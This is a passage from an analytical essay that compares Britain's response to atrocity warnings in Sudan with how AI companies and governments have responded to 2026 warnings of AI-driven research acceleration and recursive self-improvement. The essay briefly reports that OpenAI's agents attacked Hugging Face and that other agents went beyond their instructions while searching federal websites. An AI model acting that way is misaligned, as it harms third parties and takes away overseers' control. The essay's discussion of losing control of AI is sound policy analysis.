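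This testimony is useful, but it doesn't establish that officials expected more blame for acting than for waiting. Neither witness named anyone who had suffered for raising a false alarm. Ferguson did not know who had chosen the least ambitious option or what had happened to them afterwards. The instruction to warn only once is the best evidence that officials feared false alarms, but it could also have come from officials who thought ministers would take a second warning less seriously.

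Some officials did want to do more. Raymond described a British diplomat who, in September 2025, was despairing at the lack of options from London. Raymond's team drafted a cable for the diplomat to send, asking the government to prepare at once for genocidal killing in El Fasher. He believes the diplomat sent it but doesn't know. If so, the record of London's reply would be a very good test of the rival accounts.

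### How much Britain wanted to stop it

Britain did more about El Fasher than an indifferent government would have. It drafted resolution 2736, and when its effect wore off, Britain tried again with the resolution that Russia vetoed. It spent £231 million on the Sudan crisis in 2024–25. David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, visited refugees in Chad and hosted a conference on Sudan in London in April 2025.

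The RSF overran Zamzam during that conference. The camp held at least 500,000 people by Raymond's estimate, many of them too weak from hunger to survive an escape through the desert. He knows of no British statement about the attack. The MP David Mundell complained in October that ministers had made no statement to Parliament solely on Sudan since the conference, and had resisted making one even about the conference itself. Chapman answered that governments tend to make statements on subjects MPs are interested in.

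A statement would have taken almost no effort, but it might not have saved anyone in Zamzam either. Still, a government that relies on diplomatic pressure can't consistently call public statements useless, and Britain soon spoke publicly after El Fasher fell. It called an emergency session of the Security Council for 30 October, according to a Commons record on Parallel Parliament (2025), and added £5 million in aid.

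Raymond thinks the missing element was public demand. Twenty years earlier, students, celebrities and religious leaders had marched for Darfur. This time hardly anyone did, and he told MPs that the conversation would be very different "if people in Manchester were burning Emirates jerseys". But as with Bosnia, a response to public pressure would not show how much leaders cared.

There is good evidence that the government expected a massacre and was weighing other interests. But charging any particular minister with a lack of will also requires evidence that the minister thought confronting the UAE would work, and nobody has produced any. Official advice from 2024 or 2025 could settle this. Advice that public criticism would backfire would support the cost account, while advice that it would probably work but damage trade would support the will account. Raymond has asked for an inquiry to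 look for this advice.

Without them, the most likely diagnosis depends on the action. Britain probably couldn't have got peacekeepers sent, and it probably failed to support local protection because a small team was overstretched and nobody fixed that. Its silence about the UAE was probably due in part to a lack of will in the loose sense, meaning that ministers wanted the killing to stop but wanted other things more. The evidence for this is better than it is for most of the American officials in 1994, because the British government's own staff described the competing interests to an official reviewer.

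### El Obeid in 2026

El Obeid is the capital of North Kordofan, the state east of Darfur. In June 2026 the RSF and its allies gathered for an assault on the city. Gavin, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, listed those who raised the alarm within a few days of each other: the US government, the UN's human rights chief, its Secretary-General and a group of international charities working in Sudan. Raymond warned that the city had one road in and one road out, so civilians fleeing an attack would crowd onto a single road in the middle of the rainy season, with a high risk of cholera.

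By then Britain had a new body for dealing with such warnings, the Coalition for Atrocity Prevention and Justice in Sudan, which it had launched on 26 February with Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway. According to the UK government's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review*, the coalition's aims include protecting communities and increasing the consequences for those who commit atrocities. Ministers were also paying more attention. When ICAI followed up its review after six months, it found encouraging early progress, including more work on protecting civilians.

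The Foreign Office also handled the new warnings differently. Its humanitarian director, Will Hines, told the International Development Committee that staff had turned reports from the region into specific instructions for embassies, and that ministers had spoken to their counterparts in Egypt and the UAE. He called this "clearly a better model" than the previous one. Chapman said Britain had set out public consequences for the warring parties at the UN the week before. Earlier that afternoon, Raymond had said that nobody had yet laid out consequences for the RSF, the army and their backers. They may have disagreed about whether a warning that names no penalty counts as setting out consequences.

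In July Britain called for an urgent debate at the UN Human Rights Council on the siege, and the debate led to an inquiry by the fact-finding mission. In October the Coalition helped renew the mission's mandate, Britain and 31 partners issued a joint statement on access for aid, and the Coalition issued another on the anniversary of the killings in El Fasher. The minister Kirsty McNeill listed these steps in a written answer of 17 November, published as UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026). She did not mention a protection force, public criticism of the UAE, or what had happened to the people of El Obeid since the July debate.

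Andemariam and colleagues had already complained that the Coalition mostly issued statements, pledged aid and imposed uncoordinated sanctions. The steps McNeill listed fit that description, apart from the inquiry. Gavin was harsher in June. She thought some penalty would change the UAE's behaviour, but that nobody able to impose it was willing to, for fear of losing investments or military bases.

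If El Obeid escapes a massacre, that alone would not show that the warnings worked. The RSF might lack the strength to take the city, or the army might defend it better than it defended El Fasher. A massacre would not show that nobody tried to prevent it, either. Governments' actions are better evidence of their reasons than how the siege ends.

Britain's faster response in 2026 gives the institution account some support. The department had reorganised how it handled warnings, and instructions went out within days. But ministers had also just seen an atrocity forecast come true, and newspapers and MPs were watching, so the new procedures may explain only part of the faster response.

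Britain's silence about the UAE is more informative because it did not change. It lasted through a Conservative government and a Labour one, and through warnings that ranged from a forecast to reports of a city under siege. It continued after El Fasher, when no official could plausibly think that the danger was exaggerated or that raising the alarm would look foolish. Vague warnings and the fear of false alarms therefore explain it poorly. The remaining explanations are Chapman's, that Britain would lose influence it needs if it criticized the UAE, and Raymond's, that Britain values the relationship too much to risk it.

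Ministers could help outsiders tell these apart. If they believe private influence works, they could set a target and a deadline for it, such as a fall in the number of drones reaching the RSF within three months, and commit to speaking publicly if they miss it. They could share the target with the committee in confidence to avoid offending anyone. A government that kept missing its targets and still stayed silent would find it much harder to argue that it was being quiet only for the sake of the Sudanese.

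## Applying the same checks to warnings of rapid AI acceleration

In 2026 a growing number of people warned of AI acceleration, a marked speed-up in AI progress that happens chiefly because AI systems do more of the research. They included the heads of two leading AI companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In July, 1,134 people who work at such companies signed a letter about the pace of development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Most of the measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models.

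The fear is that better AI will speed up the research that produces better AI, until companies have built systems far more capable than people without knowing how to control them. In the extreme case, AI models would build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

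Rapid AI acceleration differs from a mass atrocity in that nobody is planning the harm, and the people developing AI are the ones who would have to slow down. But executives and governments have received a warning, and any of the four accounts might explain how little or how much they have done about it.

### How clear the warnings are

The most careful warning is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it without payment from Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen of the company's employees and studying internal data, including test results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

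The public part of their case relies mainly on an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

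This describes what is happening now more precisely than almost any atrocity warning does, but it is much less precise about the harm. Unlike Nathaniel Raymond's warnings about El Fasher, "twice as fast" does not specify who is in danger, what will go wrong, when, or how likely it is.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, tried to get from the rate to a date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

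1. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If the two used to contribute equally, methods now have to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need a boost of between four times (2²) and nine times (3²).
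3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing boost. Her guess for today is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. This appears to support Cotra's estimate well, although METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Cotra then points out that faster research should produce better AI, which should speed up research further. If nothing interrupts this, the simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

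Whether anything will interrupt the acceleration is therefore very important. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But he adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

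Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the information could help other developers go faster. Publishing evidence of AI acceleration might cause more of it, a dilemma that atrocity warnings rarely involve. The redacted evidence is not necessarily conclusive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together.

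### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own line

Anthropic has a written policy with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it wrote that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk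 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Either basis is sufficient under the policy. Cotra thinks the evidence observed from current models was already sufficient.

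With an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.03, and the difference wouldn't matter in practice. The dispute over the threshold makes the experts look more divided than they are. Still, someone who read only the public report in August would have had a more reassuring picture than Anthropic's staff, and could reasonably have put off a decision because of it.

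### Disagreement about what to measure

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a common yardstick. Companies train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text. Suppose it gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece that actually comes next, over N pieces. Then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

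A model that always gave the correct piece a 1 in 4 chance would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to do things like write code and solve science problems. Companies can also shift the number by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.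 Four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores worse than o1 and o3. A regulator watching only the loss would have seen no difference between GPT-4o and o1.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much this matters, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true at the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be well worth having, though most people would not call it a limit, because progress would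 continue.

This disagreement supports the vagueness account only for some government responses. A government can't write a legal limit until somebody settles what to measure, but it can send inspectors into AI companies before then, because by every available measure, AI seems to be improving quickly.

### A danger with no base rate

When a frightening report arrives, an analyst can start from the base rate of mass killing. No such figure exists for AI acceleration, because nobody has automated AI research before and there are no past cases to show how often it ends badly.

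How people should respond to the same evidence depends heavily on how likely they thought disaster was before seeing it. Suppose that evidence like METR's is ten times as likely if the world is heading for an AI disaster as it is if not. Someone who began with a 1 percent chance of disaster should now think it is about 9 percent, while someone who began with 30 percent should think it is about 81 percent. They could agree on every number METR published and still want very different policies. Measuring the acceleration more precisely would do little to reduce their disagreement.

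The record of past forecasts is a partial substitute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks people who were surprised by the result had made a mistake earlier, because insiders had been warning loudly about it for some time. Some careful forecasters, then, underestimated the acceleration. Their error is little evidence of whether forecasts of harm are too high or too low. To judge that, researchers would need a list of past AI warnings that includes the ones that came to nothing.

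The International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma": early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence of a risk may leave society unprepared for it. George and Holl's reply about atrocity warnings applies here too, since modest steps don't require much confidence in a warning, but it doesn't help with more demanding steps.

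### What slowing down would cost and achieve

Anthropic has taken one step that seems to put it at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (getting it to behave as its developers intend) and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

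The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might develop, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so a training run that starts in January can use whatever the staff discovered in the meantime.

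Other measures would achieve more. Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland's group estimated how long each would postpone two milestones if companies kept it up as AI advanced:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
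|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. But the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. A short wait that slows the research can achieve more than a longer delay to one training run.

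A company that slows down alone lets its rivals free-ride, and it can delay the world's most advanced AI only until the nearest rival catches up. If the leading company stops for a year and its nearest rival is three months behind, the delay is three months. If every American company stopped and Chinese companies were nine months behind, the delay would be nine months, and a full year's delay would require China to pause too.

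Real rivals wouldn't keep to a fixed speed. They might slow down without a leader to copy, or speed up by hiring its researchers and winning its customers. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But the simple version explains why many people in the industry say they would slow down if others did, and it suggests that much of the value of a pause depends on decisions no single company controls.

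Amodei also argues against stopping alone because he thinks Anthropic can move other companies towards safer practices, and can do so best as a leading company. Jenny Chapman defended Britain's silence over the United Arab Emirates in much the same way. Both arguments could be right, but both also recommend what the speaker's organisation already wanted to do. Outsiders should ask for examples where such influence changed something. Amodei says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals nearly always take more interest in it. This is only a partial example, because taking an interest in a practice is much less than adopting it.

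He calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. But Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. He believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

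President Donald Trump also cited the lead over China when OpenAI paused its training in September. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading by a lot and meant to keep it that way, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A large lead is a strange reason for refusing to slow down, since it would let the United States slow down and still be ahead. His reasoning makes more sense if he thinks there is little to gain by slowing, and Condon reports that he considers AI fears overblown.

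The explanation that people fail to act because they would lose too much and achieve too little therefore applies to AI better than any of the others. Anyone who slowed down alone would lose a lot and achieve little because rivals would keep going, whether or not anybody is callous. Unlike a rescue mission in Rwanda, slowing down would also delay medical treatments and other benefits of AI, so some people would count lives on both sides. This explanation does not excuse anyone from trying to get an agreement, because an agreement would reduce what each party loses by slowing down.

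### Who gets the blame for a pause

An executive who stops a training run for no good reason immediately loses money and falls behind rivals, and everybody knows who made the decision. An executive who stops too late can share the blame with every other company and with the governments that let them continue. As in the example of the weapons raid, a pause that prevents a disaster also looks the same as one that nobody needed.

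OpenAI's actions fit this fairly well. It halted development of its models twice in three months, each time after a problem became public. The first halt came in July, after it emerged that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. The second halt came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. After such an incident, an executive who carries on may get more blame than one who stops. But executives also learn more about the danger from incidents, so the cost account could explain the timing as well.

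Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. If these companies acted only out of fear of blame, they would not pause before anything had happened. But the delay came less than a month after METR had drawn attention to the company's speed, so fear of blame may still have had some influence.

Anthropic's changing statements about its threshold may also reflect what it could be blamed for. Investors can sue a company for hiding a risk but seldom sue one for exaggerating it, so a share filing is a natural place for a warning. Between August and November, Anthropic went from saying "not yet" to saying it had met the threshold, although METR's figures for the underlying speed-up were close to two both times. The company may instead have become more confident about its next models, which is the reason it gave. Comparing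 its internal forecasts from August and November would help tell these explanations apart.

A larger difference from atrocity warnings is that the response would also bind the companies raising the alarm. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compared the OpenAI chief executive's worries to a satirical newspaper headline and added, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on superintelligence but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Roméo Dallaire had nothing to sell, but a company might issue such warnings to advertise how powerful its products are, or to win rules that would burden its competitors more than itself.

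Suspicion is reasonable, but less so when a warning hurts the company giving it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores would show competitors where it stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. METR's findings are also harder to dismiss as advertising, since METR does not sell AI models and publicly criticised Anthropic's account of the same facts.

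The companies control much of what everyone else sees, as the UN Secretariat did in 1994. But METR had reserved the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so the public at least knows that it is missing most of the best evidence. One remedy would be to let elected officials read the unredacted version, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

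Governments have so far relied mostly on voluntary promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and several companies signed in September, encourages companies to let in outside evaluators, much as Amodei had suggested. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. It also reported that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

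Dates like these give prevention a deadline, which Call and Campbell noted it usually lacks, and make it possible to see who is late. But auditing alone does not slow AI development, and signatories to a voluntary accord have little to fear from missing the date. OpenAI's proposal for limits has the same weakness. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

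Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a simpler institutional problem, slowness, and compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A slow legislature might fail to act in time even if every member wanted to act and nobody feared blame. The institution account, as defined for atrocities, therefore covers only part of the problem, since it explains why a single executive hesitates better than why a law takes two years to pass.

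### What people gave up after warning

Words are weak evidence of will, so it helps to set each call for action beside any sacrifice that the same people made.

| Who | What they called for | Costly acts |
|---|---|---|
| AI company employees, July | American support for international work on pacing AI development | None known as a group |
| Amodei, September and November | A slowdown, and laws to enforce it | A delay of at least six weeks; a trial of 14-day waits |
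| Altman and Brockman, November | Agreed limits on superintelligence | None yet, but two earlier halts and the release of perplexity scores |
| Andy Burnham, British prime minister, November | International agreement that humans must keep control of AI | None yet |

The employees had little power to slow their companies except by refusing to work, so the empty cell is weaker evidence about them than it would be about a chief executive. Burnham made his call on 30 November, and it would be unfair to expect much from him within days. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement. But he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which puts off the step most within his power.

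Amodei's delay cannot be as large a sacrifice as he suggests and also as ineffective as Lifland's group estimates, at least if both are measured by lost research progress. If research continues and dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, Anthropic has probably not lost six weeks of progress either. Its customers may wait longer for a product, which costs money, but its position in the race may hardly have changed. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, and that would be a lasting sacrifice.

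Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for sometimes doing the right thing to its own disadvantage but does not think this is enough. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company is racing to superintelligence to lead a race to better safety, and so encourages its rivals to run both races. If the best safety practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes, the gains in safety do not justify encouraging the race to superintelligence.

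By the narrow definition of will, Amodei and the leadership of OpenAI have some will to slow down. It is much harder to say that the industry has political will in the strict sense, because it has not settled on a solution. OpenAI favours limits based on perplexity and other measures, Anthropic is trying waiting periods, and Lifland's group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. They largely agree about the problem, so the lack of a common policy does not show that none of them cares.

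### When the danger is to the decision-makers' own public

Samantha Power's argument about Rwanda depended on the victims being far from American voters. An AI disaster could kill the leaders' own citizens, and perhaps the leaders and their families, so the simplest version of the political will explanation does not apply. Under the decision rule, a government that does little about a danger at home is very unlikely to place a low value on the lives at stake. It is more likely to think that the danger is small, that acting won't help, or that the sacrifice is too large.

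Suppose a government believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will kill 10 million of its citizens, and that some rule would remove a tenth of that risk. The rule would save 1,000 lives on average. American regulators often value a life at around 10 million dollars or more, so the rule would be worth 10 billion dollars. If the government put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the same rule would be worth only 100 million dollars. Two leaders who cared equally about their citizens could differ a hundredfold in what they would spend, and with no base rate, neither could easily prove the other wrong.

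Leaders can still lack will in a looser sense. They may care about their citizens but care more about this year's growth or staying ahead of China, and they may discount a harm that might arrive after they have left office. Amodei and his rivals also have fortunes and reputations at stake. Self-interest can distort what people believe, since someone who profits from a race has a reason to think it is safe.

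Mowshowitz comes closest to blaming a lack of will. He writes that "the labs could choose to stop" and that governments could stop them, and he doesn't think anyone lacked information, because people with inside knowledge had already made their alarm public. His argument is persuasive about governments, which can bind every company in their territory at once, but less so about a single company, which would achieve little by stopping alone. The labs would need an agreement to stop together.

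The opposite view is that the warnings do not yet justify burdensome action. Trump holds it, but the best evidence for it comes from METR, which measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks, estimated a range of acceleration whose low end was not far above zero, and agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. These are good reasons not to withdraw the July models, but weaker reasons to do nothing about the next ones, because low risk in one generation is weak evidence about the next if each arrives sooner than the last. The view is also a much weaker argument against measures that impose little burden, such as giving independent evaluators access to company data, which would be worth having even if the chance of disaster were very small.

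Reading the redacted evidence would be one of the easiest measures to take. It would not slow any company down or give China anything, provided that officials kept the evidence secret. A president who doubts that AI is dangerous but cares about the answer has good reason to ask for it. If the administration read the evidence and still thought the fears overblown, its inaction would reflect a judgement about the danger, which others could dispute. If it never asked for the evidence, doubt would be a much less convincing explanation for its inaction.
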